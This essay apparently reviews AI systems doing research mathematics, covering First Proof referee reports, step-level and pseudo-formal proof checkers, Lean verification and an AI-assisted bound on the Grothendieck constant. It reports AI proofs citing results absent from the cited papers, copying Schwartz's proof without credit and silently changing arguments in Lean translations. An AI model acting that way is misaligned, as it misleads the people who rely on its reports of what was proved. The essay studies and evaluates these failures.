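### The missing hard step

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the June referees repeatedly saw the same pattern, in which AI solutions tended to work out the routine parts in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the most difficult step. One correct proof includes a justification that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. ChatGPT's solution to the matroid problem covered a long stretch of easy material clearly, but had only one vague paragraph in place of the crucial argument. There, ChatGPT claimed that the result follows from standard arguments, which do not suffice, and cited important books and papers that have nothing to do with it.

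This reverses the usual signs of quality. When a human manuscript handles small points carefully, a referee often assumes the author was also careful with the large ones, and so skims. With these proofs, it would be wiser to start by finding and reading the step that everything else depends on.

AI-written proofs often use false citations to fill gaps. The metric geometry problem, from Larry Guth of MIT, is to find what limits apply when one four-dimensional box is mapped onto another without enlarging areas. ChatGPT's solution cites a numbered proposition in an earlier paper by Guth for a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, then deduces the result in a line or two. Guth's paper contains no such statement. On the von Neumann algebra problem, Momus made up a definition of the central concept and cited a paper written before anyone had defined that concept in the required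 generality.

Other false claims were easier to catch. Momus's solution to Guth's problem states two inequalities on its first page, and a referee refuted both by changing the size of the boxes. Multiplying the boxes' dimensions by c multiplies one side of each inequality by c⁴ and the other by c⁵, so a suitable choice of c reverses the inequality. This check takes a minute and doesn't require understanding the rest of the proof.

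The editors' summaries describe no clear case of a wrong sign or a dropped term deep inside a long calculation, which is perhaps the error people fear most in a machine-written proof. The nearest is ProofCouncil's solution to the von Neumann algebra problem. One referee called its computations "very confusing and unjustified", and another thought an expert would need between two days and a week to repair the whole solution. Perhaps the models had become good at algebra by then. Referees who had two days to work may also have missed such errors, especially in dense proofs. One referee who accepted the UCLA proof in lattice theory warned that its arguments were quite difficult to check line by line.

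### A worked case: absent shareholders

The discrete probability problem, from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, is elementary enough to follow in full. Suppose each shareholder of a company attends a meeting with probability p, independently of the others. For which values of p do those present hold at least a fraction p of the shares with probability at least p, however the shares are divided?

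Large values of p mostly fail. If two people each own half the company and p lies between ½ and 1, both have to come, and the probability of that is p², which is less than p. If three people each own a third and p lies between ⅓ and ½, at least two have to come. The probability of that is 3p² − 2p³, which is also less than p. At p = 0.4, it is 0.352. The value p = ½ is an exception because either the people present or the people absent hold at least half the shares, and by symmetry each group is equally likely to do so.

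That leaves the range from 0 to ⅓, where a neat proof covers some values. If p = 1/k, we can send each shareholder at random to one of k rooms. Some room must contain at least 1/k of the shares. All the rooms are alike, so the first room does with probability at least 1/k. Each shareholder lands in the first room with probability 1/k, so the group in it has the same distribution as the group at the meeting.

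For a fraction such as p = j/n, we use the same idea with n rooms and open j of them. We now need to know that at least a fraction j/n of all possible choices of j rooms contain an average share or more. When n is at least 4j, this follows from the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a statement about sums of numbers that mathematicians have only partly proved in almost forty years. Milojević and Sudakov noticed the connection and used a partial result by Alexey Pokrovskiy to prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that it holds for every p up to ⅓, but think that proving this may be as hard as proving the conjecture itself.

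ProofCouncil found the counterexamples for large p and proved the case p = 1/k. It also proved the case p = 2/k for every k from 6 upwards, which the referees believed to be new. Its main tool was a version of the room-counting statement, but it did not identify this as a known conjecture and so never found Pokrovskiy's theorem. The referees judged the mathematics correct and asked for minor revisions. ProofCouncil therefore passed with a partial answer to a question that the human experts had also answered only in part.

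The UCLA harness and ChatGPT tried to settle the whole range up to ⅓. Each relied on one lemma that reduces any division of the shares to equal divisions and another that handles the equal case. Both systems credited these lemmas to published papers that do not contain them. The referees constructed a counterexample to UCLA's first lemma. A slightly weaker version of ChatGPT's first lemma would imply a form of a conjecture by Endre Csóka that is still open and probably at least as hard as the other conjecture. The rest of ChatGPT's argument appears to be correct.

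A reader who checked every line but trusted the citations would have accepted a proof of something that nobody knew how to prove. The fault is confined to one unsupported lemma, but that lemma contains all of the difficulty. Repairing it would mean solving an open problem, so in effect the plan has failed too. The two solutions also went wrong in nearly the same way, which is less surprising because both systems ran on GPT-5.5 Pro. Anyone who had used one system to check the other might have been reassured, which is the danger Etingof describes when models agree.

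### A worked case: one wrong word

ProofCouncil's best result was on the stochastic equations problem, from Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti. The problem concerns a model of a string with both ends pinned at height zero. The string smooths out as heat does, random noise shakes it at every point, and any part at height exactly zero gets an extra upward push. The task was to prove or disprove that the string can have at most one long-run statistical equilibrium. The push is concentrated so sharply at a single height that the classical methods for proving uniqueness fail. The three contributors spent four to five weeks on their proof and needed people from two specialities to finish it.

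ProofCouncil's proof has two parts. The first, harder part bounds the effect of the push by dividing time into short intervals, approximating the push on each, and controlling the sum with the stochastic sewing lemma, a result by Khoa Lê. The bound lets the second part treat the push as a small disturbance of an ordinary random string and apply Girsanov's theorem, a standard tool for comparing random processes. This shows that if the ordinary string in equilibrium has no chance of being in some set of shapes, then the pushed string, whatever its starting shape, has no chance of being there after a given time. Uniqueness follows by a classical argument.

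The human proof also uses sewing estimates, but in a different way and to reach a weaker intermediate result. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless, though they wanted the first lemma's importance stated before its proof.

ChatGPT also claimed a complete proof. It correctly showed that an equilibrium exists, which is the easy half. To prove uniqueness, it needed a similar statement about every starting shape, which it called the "key point". But it took this statement from a published theorem that guarantees it only for almost every starting shape, leaving out those to which the known equilibrium gives probability zero. A second equilibrium, if there were one, could consist entirely of those shapes, so the theorem does not rule out a second equilibrium, which the proof had to do.

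All three referees rejected the solution. The editors add that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. The cited theorem exists and is on the right subject, and the solution misquotes it by only one word. ChatGPT had identified what needed proving, and its plan was close to the one that worked. On this problem ProofCouncil cost $313 and ChatGPT $11, so the harness may have found the missing lemma simply because its larger budget allowed enough attempts.

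### Other routes to a proof

Several of the passing proofs did not follow the human proofs. Problem 9 was to find a family of objects counted by certain numbers in algebra. Three systems each found a different family, and none matched the contributors' own. The referees thought ProofCouncil's family was the nicest of the three and simpler than the human answer, though a little contrived. On the topology problem, ProofCouncil showed that the whole shape in its counterexample is a sphere, which is more than the other solutions proved.

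The discrete geometry problem is at the other extreme. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had proved that a paper Möbius band, a strip joined end to end with a half twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he replaced the bending of paper with a different class of maps, so that no system could simply quote his theorem. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could adapt it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might work for years. He wrote in advance that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

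Three systems passed, all by translating Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels on the diagrams, without citing it. UCLA's solution didn't cite it either, and ChatGPT's cited it only as background for the second half. The organisers remark that such a paper from a human author would raise a charge of plagiarism. The second half of ProofCouncil's solution contained a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees. But most of the strategy in the three solutions was Schwartz's, and the systems' contribution was to recognise that it applied and carry it over. Mathematicians do this all the time and value it, but they also cite the source. Without the citation, a reader would credit the system with far more invention than it showed.

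### What a pass or a fail can tell us

A proof passes only if its strategy works and its steps are correct, so a fail does not show which was missing. In principle the June verdicts could have shown this, since major revisions were for a sound strategy badly carried out and rejection was for a strategy in doubt. But the referees could not always separate the two, so the 19 rejections do not necessarily mean 19 bad strategies. ProofCouncil's matroid solution depended on one fact that is not in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true, spent a long time looking for a proof, and debated whether to reject the solution before they did. They also rejected ChatGPT's solution to the string problem because of one misquoted theorem.

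The referees' written reports are more informative than their verdicts. On Guth's problem, a referee found that ProofCouncil had some of the ideas in his solution "but not the most novel idea", so its strategy fell short. In the matroid problem, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang asked whether a certain order-reversing symmetry extends from a small collection of objects to a larger one. Beforehand, they gave a strong AI system a 60 to 70 percent chance of seeing that the answer is yes and constructing the extension, but only a 40 to 50 percent chance of verifying it properly. No system passed, and in the three more serious attempts the referees complained mainly about missing or incomprehensible justification. The prediction took only a few sentences to write and makes these failures much easier to interpret.

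The test includes some strategic choice, because four of the June problems (1, 5, 7 and 8) left open whether the answer was yes or no. The editors identify only two of the 16 solutions to these problems as arguing for the wrong answer, both from Momus. In the topology problem, the human authors had spent two or three hours trying to prove a false statement before they looked for a counterexample and found one at once. All four AI systems submitted counterexamples. These results compare well with ChatGPT's performance on the spheres, but the June questions were neutral and invited both answers, whereas Tao was already trying to prove the inequality. The finished solutions also do not show how much time, if any, each system first spent pursuing the wrong answer. Another four problems removed the choice by stating the theorem and asking for a proof.

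In the February paper, Abouzaid and colleagues restrict the experiment to the last and best-specified stage of research, when the question and the framework are already in place. The organisers deliberately left out the largest decisions, which are choosing questions, making new definitions and developing theories. Most of the February questions were lemmas from larger works, and the authors had needed significant effort to identify them as the crucial steps. A system that proves one of these lemmas starts after a mathematician has decided that it is worth proving. In June the organisers wrote that they had no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

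## How can individual steps be checked by machine?

First Proof needed thirty specialists and two days to referee 39 short proofs, so there is demand for programs that check steps automatically. Both the proofs and the checkers have to be very accurate, because even a small error rate per step adds up over a long argument.

Suppose a proof has 100 steps and each is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For a 95 percent chance of all 100 being right, a system could make at most about one error in 2,000 steps on average.

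Real errors are not independent, so the share of correct steps is an even weaker guide to how many proofs are correct. In 100 proofs of 100 steps each, with 99 percent of all steps correct, there are 100 wrong steps. These could be spread one to a proof, leaving no proof correct, or confined to ten proofs, leaving 90 correct.

By the same arithmetic, a checker that wrongly rejects 1 percent of correct steps will reject about 63 percent of correct 100-step proofs.

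### Writing out every step

The simplest automatic check is to ask a language model whether a proof is right. Many mathematicians do this, but *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that models miss many errors and flag some that don't exist. A model that reads a whole proof at once can accept a false claim because it is written in confident, technical prose.

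Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, makes the model do more work before it gives a verdict. The model first splits the proof into its smallest deductions, copying the original sentences word for word. It then writes a fuller version of each deduction, which has to reach the same conclusion by the same route. Everything the deduction uses goes under one of three headings:

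- local context, meaning assumptions and earlier results from the proof itself that still apply at that point
- outside knowledge, meaning theorems from elsewhere, each with a proof or a precise source and a note on why it applies
- background, meaning routine algebra and logic

One of Sun's examples is the usual proof that √2 is irrational, which includes the step that a is even because a² is even. The local context for this step is that a is an integer and a² is even, and the outside knowledge is that any integer with an even square is even.

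Every step starts as "open". The model marks it "verified" only if the written deduction is complete and every outside theorem has support, and "flawed" only if it can point to a specific mistake, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. A second pass then reconsiders the objection and reopens the step if the problem is only one of wording or convention. If the model can neither justify nor refute a step, the step stays open, and the model may split it into smaller ones.

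The checker accepts a proof when it has verified every step and rejects it as soon as the second pass confirms a flaw. If five attempts in a row neither verify nor split a step, it gives up and rejects the proof. The rule about outside knowledge suits AI-written proofs because First Proof's referees often found false citations in place of the hard step.

Sun tested the method with GPT-5.4 on 21 proofs of First Proof's February problems, 11 valid and 10 invalid. The method rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the valid ones. With an ordinary prompt, the same model accepted two or three of the invalid proofs on average. But a simpler version of the method, which read one sentence at a time and did not sort its sources, also judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, nine valid and nine invalid. The full method rejected one more invalid proof and one more valid one. That is a reasonable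 tradeoff for someone who wants to build on a result, but a difference of one proof is weak evidence that the full method is stricter.

There are other reasons for caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to find flaws or gaps, but Sun suspects that its training included public discussion of the problems, which would make the test too easy for it. Separately, Sun ran the step-level checker ten times on a shortened version of one invalid proof, which relied on a rule about Euler characteristics that holds for finite spaces but not for the infinite one in question. The checker accepted the proof once. When it did flag the step, it gave the bad reason that the step contradicted earlier lines, which is expected in a proof by contradiction like this one.

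### A valid proof refused

The three valid proofs that the checker did not accept all depended on things that specialists leave unsaid. One concerned a group inside a semisimple Lie group, a kind of continuous symmetry group. Specialists assume that such groups are linear, meaning their elements can be written as matrices, but the general definition also allows groups that are not. The checker used the general definition without the missing assumption, so it could not complete the proof. When Sun supplied the assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the checker verified every step.

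The other two were proofs for a problem about kernels, which are tables of similarities between data points. The proofs divided by the entries on the table's diagonal, which could be zero under the stated condition. Experts assume these entries are positive.

A referee from the field would have accepted all three proofs without comment. The complaints are false alarms for someone deciding whether to trust the theorem. But they describe the written proofs accurately, and an author revising the paper would find them fairly useful and could answer each one by adding a sentence.

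### Pseudo-formalization

Sun's method keeps the proof in its original order, whereas the method in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model rewrite it as a set of modules. Each module has its premises, its conclusion and a proof in ordinary language. It also lists the other modules it relies on, and these dependencies may not form a loop, which rules out circular arguments. A module can also inherit assumptions from the section that contains it, such as "let S be a set of rational numbers".

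The model then checks each module separately, given only the module, its assumptions and the statements of the modules it relies on. A final call discards objections that are trivial or that come from the rewriting, and matches the rest to places in the original text. Users can repeat the whole process and reject a proof if any run finds an error. This catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

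A competition proof shows why isolating steps helps. One part proved that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. A reader of the full proof might remember the earlier result only as "something about signs" and miss the error, whereas the rewritten version puts the exact statement next to the lemma that misuses it.

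To test the method on research mathematics, Barkallah and colleagues turned First Proof's June referee reports into a benchmark. They left out one of the four systems, whose proofs had too many errors, and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. This left 13 flawed proofs, with 24 separate errors among them, and 3 correct proofs. A checker had to find the error and explain correctly what was wrong.

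| Method, one run with GPT-5.5 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-formalization | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Direct reading of the original proof | 0.76 | 0.54 |

Pseudo-formalization found about 16 of the 24 errors the referees had identified, and direct reading found about 13. The two methods had similar precision, the share of objections that matched one of those errors. More runs raised pseudo-formalization's recall, the share of the errors it found, to 0.71 but hardly helped direct reading.

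Three extra errors in 16 proofs is a modest gain. The true precision may be somewhat higher, because a few of the unmatched objections could point to real errors that the referees missed. The selection probably also made the test easier, since a checker would have most trouble with solutions that divide the referees. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organisers, is also an author of the paper.

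The results on ordinary research papers are less encouraging. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a named lemma or theorem. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40 percent of the known errors. The tests used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model now well behind the best, but the papers are closer to what a journal referee reads.

In some of their other experiments, on competition proofs, the model did much worse when it saw only one step and the problem statement than when it saw the full solution. Splitting a proof is useful only if each piece comes with the right premises. Without the final sorting of objections, the method also did worse than direct reading.

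### What Lean's kernel guarantees

Both of these methods rely on a language model's opinion of each step. Lean instead checks each step against a fixed set of rules. People and AI systems usually write Lean proofs with tactics, commands such as "simplify" or "use induction". Lean expands the tactics into a complete formal proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks every inference. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that soundness does not depend on the tactics, so a faulty tactic or a model that writes nonsense can make a proof fail but cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

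Lee (2026) points out in *(auto)formalization, but why* that the guarantee is relative to the axioms and assumptions in use. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* allows three standard axioms, and one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Any skipped proof or extra assumed result appears in that list. This deals with false citations rather well. In Lean, ChatGPT would have had to prove the theorem it misquoted in the random string problem or leave it visible as an assumption.

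The kernel is itself software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI help. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, and otherwise tripling it and adding 1, always leads to 1. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of the bug report. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted it because of a different bug.

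Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence against relying on independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case where one caught an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs at once. His argument is stronger in this case, since nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug and an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. But Paulson's point about the track record still holds, and a second checker is of little use to people who don't update it.

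Lean's developers have since reduced the risk further. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche, a kernel with its own formal proof of consistency. Users can now recheck a project with the official kernel and four others in one command. Most of the remaining risk is a fault in the compiler or other software beneath the kernel, and two of the kernels use different compilers to guard against that. In *Riemann con leche*, con-leche's creator recounts how mathematicians used it to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November (Breitner, 2026). Breitner also says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to.

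### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A much more common problem is that Lean has checked a proof of the wrong statement. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal statement is false.

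That slip does no lasting harm, because nobody will be able to prove the false statement. A slip that makes the theorem trivially true is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a proof of it. This happens, for example, if a definition accidentally excludes every object that the theorem is about.

Sometimes the formal theorem covers less than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of the 290 cases with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw the paper next to working Lean code could easily assume that the code verified the main result. Three papers without Lean code have been withdrawn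 because of a sign error, the kind of local mistake that the kernel would have caught.

Checking a formal statement can be a large job in itself. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding the formal statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This reasoning works for some errors. If the list left out a group, the statement would be false and no proof would exist. But an overly broad definition could make an incorrect statement provable.

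Even when the formal statement is correct, the written proof may be wrong. An AI system that only has to produce working Lean code can change the argument or fill a gap without reporting it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. The Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This doesn't by itself cast doubt on the formal theorem, but it matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse part of it.

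Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result, and in practice one can often ask the author what was meant. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that stops whenever a statement has more than one reading and asks the author to choose. The tool could have settled the question about linear groups in a few seconds. *Beyond the Library* (2026) uses a test that takes less work, in which AI agents translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compare it with the original. This is useful for spotting a dropped condition, but the comparison again relies on a model's judgment.

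### Formalization in late 2026

Until recently, the main objection to Lean was that hardly anyone had the resources to use it. Sun and Barkallah and colleagues both give the difficulty of formalization as a reason for checking proofs in ordinary language. In May 2026, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Castelvecchi that only "a handful of problems" could be formalized, but this changed quickly.

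Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, lists several research-level results that he and his collaborators formalized within two or three weeks. Formalizing his own 145-page paper on how fluids mix took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines of code. He uses ordinary $200 subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT, sometimes several, and a server with many processors. One model plans the work and up to twelve others write the code. Before the work starts, the system writes the most important statements in Lean and "freezes" them, so that no agent can replace what it has to prove with something easier.

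Most of Armstrong's code comes from a cheap model that gets about 80 percent of it right, and stronger models fix the rest. That success rate is good enough in Lean because the kernel rejects each failure and the agents can try again, though it would be far too low for a long proof in prose. The calculation at the start of this section doesn't apply here because it assumed that nobody catches a wrong step before the next one builds on it.

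Armstrong is an expert in the mathematics and an experienced user of these tools, and he describes projects that worked. But there is plenty of other evidence. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) gives basic prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that relies only on its own contents and Mathlib, Lean's main library. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) formalizes one of the most famous theorems in topology.

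The largest projects still require a lot of computing. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem took eleven days and six billion output tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), according to *AIProver* (2026). The result is 13 million lines long, about five times the size of Mathlib. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to check it, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

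Progress also depends on what the library already contains. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests models on 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, with formal statements that mathematicians wrote and audited. Success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether a model could build the definitions and lemmas the library lacked. Because the benchmark supplies the formal statements, it doesn't test whether models can write them, which is the part of the job that most needs a human.

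Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large coordinated formalization effort but warn that a hasty one could do "lasting damage". A library full of definitions that nobody has read would make statements harder to check, because later theorems would depend on those definitions.

### Comparing the three methods

| | Strict step-level verification | Pseudo-formalization | Lean |
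|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | Accepted none of 10 invalid proofs in the main test | Missed about a third of 24 errors marked by referees | None in the formal proof, barring a kernel bug, but it cannot detect a wrong statement |
| False alarms | Refused 3 of 11 valid proofs | About a quarter of objections matched no marked error | A failed attempt may only mean that the library or the model is inadequate |
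| Cost | Many model calls for each proof | About ten calls to check a competition proof once, plus rewriting and sorting | A day or two for many papers, far more for the largest theorems |
| Readability | Long notes in ordinary language | A structured outline in ordinary language | Often hundreds of thousands of lines of code |

The figures for missed errors are not directly comparable because Sun counted whole proofs, while Barkallah and colleagues counted individual errors. A checker can reject a bad proof after finding only one of its errors. Finding each error is harder but more useful to someone who has to repair the proof.

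For a finished result that other people will build on, Lean is now clearly the best of the three, provided that someone who understands the subject reads the formal statement. The prose methods are still useful earlier, when a mathematician has a rough draft and wants to know within minutes where the weak point is. The mathematician can read a module or a list of open steps without learning Lean. An objection from either prose method is a good reason to look at a particular line, but a report with no objections is much weaker evidence, especially when the same model wrote the proof.

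Formalization can find gaps too. *Beyond the Library* reports that when the agents tried to formalize a published computer science proof, they exposed a gap in it. But if an attempt stalls, someone has to work out whether the mathematics is wrong or the agents just couldn't formalize it.

### Strategy in a fully checked proof

A complete Lean proof shows that the chosen strategy was sufficient to prove the formal statement. Before the proof is finished, an author can leave lemmas unproved, which Lean flags with a warning, and check that the main theorem follows from them. If it does, the plan will work as long as the lemmas are true. Such a check would have flagged the unsupported lemma in ChatGPT's solution to the shareholder problem.

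However, sufficiency is a low bar. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem follows an account from 1995, as Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026), while his own unfinished project follows a more modern argument. The kernel will accept either, but it doesn't assess which is shorter, clearer or easier to reuse. It also doesn't record how many other routes the system tried first, or how much they cost.

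The kernel also does not measure whether a statement was worth proving. It checks a proof of a trivial identity the same way it would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, therefore separates the correctness of a proof from its originality and significance, which need other evidence.

A checked proof may also be a poor guide to where else its method will work. Tao's argument for star-shaped surfaces would pass in Lean with star-shapedness as an assumption. If someone deleted that assumption, Lean would reject the line that needs it. But Lean would give the same error whether the general inequality was false or just needed a better proof, and the mathematician would still have to decide which to believe.

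## How does AI go wrong in choosing what to try next?

After a failed proof attempt, a mathematician has to decide whether to repair it, try a variation or change the goal. Li and colleagues recorded how an AI system handled such decisions for more than five weeks, using the harness described in the first section. The system found and proved a new bound on the Grothendieck constant, whose exact value has been an open question since 1953, but only after people had redirected it several times. The record shows what the system was doing each time they stepped in.

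### The Grothendieck constant

The problem is to choose a sign, +1 or −1, for every row and column of a table of numbers. Each entry is multiplied by the signs of its row and column, and the goal is to make the sum of the results as large as possible. Nobody knows a fast method that always works for large tables.

An easier version replaces each sign with an arrow of length 1, in a space of any dimension, and the product of two signs with the dot product of two arrows. Computers can solve this version quickly. Its best total is never smaller than the original's, because arrows along a single line behave like signs.

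The totals differ even for the 2×2 table with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The best signs give 2. But if the two row arrows are perpendicular and the column arrows lie at 45 degrees to them, each entry can contribute 1/√2, for a total of 2√2, or about 2.83, and a ratio of √2. Alexander Grothendieck proved that a single upper limit on this ratio holds for every table. The smallest such limit is the Grothendieck constant, K_G.

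To prove an upper bound on K_G, mathematicians design a rounding scheme, a recipe for turning arrows back into signs without losing too much of the total. The simplest scheme cuts the space in half at random and gives each arrow the sign of the side it lands on. Jean-Louis Krivine used a refinement of this idea in 1977 to show that K_G is at most 1.7822. For a lower bound, mathematicians had always built tables with a large ratio. Saha, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* that the best ratio, 1.6769, stood for more than four decades before two other groups improved it by less than about a trillionth.

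When the AI run began on 16 June 2026, K_G was known to lie between 1.67696 and 1.78187. The team had found the new upper bound earlier, in conversation with GPT-5.5 Pro. By 24 July the harness had called its reasoning model 2,091 times, at an estimated cost of $5,400, and the coding agent ran on a flat-rate subscription. The operators gave about 40 directives in about 240 sessions, or roughly one every six sessions.

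### Six failures and a seventh attempt

A rounding scheme with score γ proves that K_G is at most π/(2γ), so a higher score is better. Krivine's scheme scores 0.8814. The AI system got to about 0.882 and stalled.

The difficulty lies in a function H(t) = b₁t + b₃t³ + …, which measures how often a scheme gives matching signs to two arrows with dot product t. Roughly, a good scheme makes H close to a steep straight line, so b₁ should be large and the other coefficients small. In sessions 12 to 17 the system tried six ways to remove the cubic term, and all six failed because cancelling it also reduced b₁. The system recorded and labelled each failure, then began a seventh variation.

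In session 18 the operators told the AI to stop searching and use the failures to prove that no scheme could do much better. Such a proof would also give a lower bound on K_G, without requiring a table. Assaf Naor and Oded Regev showed that schemes of this kind, suitably mixed, come arbitrarily close to the true value of K_G, so if no scheme can score above some ceiling Γ, then K_G must be at least π/(2Γ).

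The directive contained no new mathematics. The team's original problem statement had already suggested this switch, and the evidence for it was in the system's own records, but the system hadn't connected the two. After the directive, it identified the Naor–Regev theorem as the right tool within the same session.

Later work shows that the operators chose well. In October, Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*, proved that K_G lies between 1.773 and 1.7799. So when the run began, the upper bound was already within 0.009 of the true value, while the lower bound was off by at least 0.096. The result also means that no scheme can score above about 0.886. A seventh variation might have gained a little, since Heilman and colleagues got their upper bound from a better scheme that mixes 32 rounding functions. But nearly all the room for improvement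 was in the lower bound. Nobody could have been sure of that in June, although six failures with the same cause were a fairly strong hint.

### From special cases to a theorem

A ceiling of 0.93669 was low enough to beat the old lower bound on K_G if it applied to every scheme. Within days the system proved a much lower ceiling, about 0.8866, but only for two-dimensional schemes. The Naor–Regev theorem requires a ceiling that covers schemes of every dimension and mixtures of them, so this result gave no bound on K_G.

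The system then tried to extend the result in fourteen of the sessions between 32 and 51. Each time, it reduced the gap to a smaller lemma, proved the lemma in a special case and left the rest open. The special cases accumulated in its memory and looked like progress.

The operators stepped in again and told the system that they did not want sharper two-dimensional results and that it should spend several sessions on theory alone. In session 55, the system reviewed the previous weeks and identified the recurring mistake, and in session 56 it found the idea that made the proof work.

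A mixed scheme picks one of several schemes at random, and its values of b₁ and b₃ are averages of theirs. Suppose we plot each scheme as a point on a graph, with b₁ on one axis and b₃ on the other. If all the points lie above a straight line, any average of them does too. With a curved boundary this can fail, and the earlier attempts had all relied on quantities that don't average properly. The system therefore looked for a straight-line constraint, and the one it eventually proved is

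b₃ ≥ 2b₁ − 11/6.

The ceiling follows quickly from this. A scheme can have score γ only if γ/b₁ + |b₃|γ³/b₁⁴, plus some further nonnegative terms, is at most 1, and b₁ is known to be at most 1.

- If b₁ is at most 11/12, the first term alone keeps γ at or below 11/12.
- If b₁ is larger, suppose γ were 11/12 and let x = γ/b₁, which is at least 11/12 but less than 1. The constraint makes b₃/b₁ at least 2 − 2x, so the first two terms add up to at least x + 2x³(1 − x). Since 2x³ is more than 1, this is more than x + (1 − x) = 1, which is not allowed. A larger γ only makes the sum larger.

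So no scheme scores above 11/12, and K_G is at least 6π/11, or about 1.7136.

Proving the constraint was the hard part. A scheme uses one function to assign signs to row arrows and another for column arrows. In session 57 the system separated where the two functions agree from where they disagree, which reduced a many-dimensional problem to one-dimensional inequalities. A computer could then verify these with rigorous control of rounding errors.

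The line with slope 2 belongs to a family, and flatter lines give better bounds:

| Slope of the line | Ceiling on the score | Lower bound on K_G | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11/12 | 6π/11 ≈ 1.7136 | Proved, and checked by the team |
| 1.8 | 49/54 | 27π/49 ≈ 1.7311 | Passed the system's own checks |
| 1.7 | 46/51 | 51π/92 ≈ 1.7415 | Passed the system's own checks |
| 1.5 | 8/9 | 9π/16 ≈ 1.7671 | Depends on an unproved inequality |

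Once it had the family, the system was inclined to pursue the strongest line it could prove. In their third major directive, the operators told it to choose a line for which it could finish the proof, check everything and write it up before trying to improve the number. In sessions 58 to 64 the system reviewed its argument and fixed a gap in the treatment of mixtures, an inequality applied in the wrong direction and a small hole in the computer verification. The first complete draft was ready about a day after the idea in session 56.

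This third directive corrected a less obvious mistake than the other two. The system got the two middle bounds within a week by the same method, so an ambitious goal was not unreasonable. But a run that tried the bottom row first might have proved nothing.

### A record that lost its warning

The most embarrassing episode happened because the system lost track of its earlier findings. In session 4 it built a fast program for scoring schemes and noted that the scores were safe only for exploration. In session 8 it proved a criterion that could have exposed an invalid score. But the short summary it read in each new session left out both the warning and the criterion. By session 44 an unchecked score from the fast program had become the run's best upper bound, 1.7802243.

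The record stood for 25 days, although the full archive contained both the lost criterion and the fact that nothing supported the record. It was withdrawn after a test in which the criterion was proved again from scratch and the record was found to have no support.

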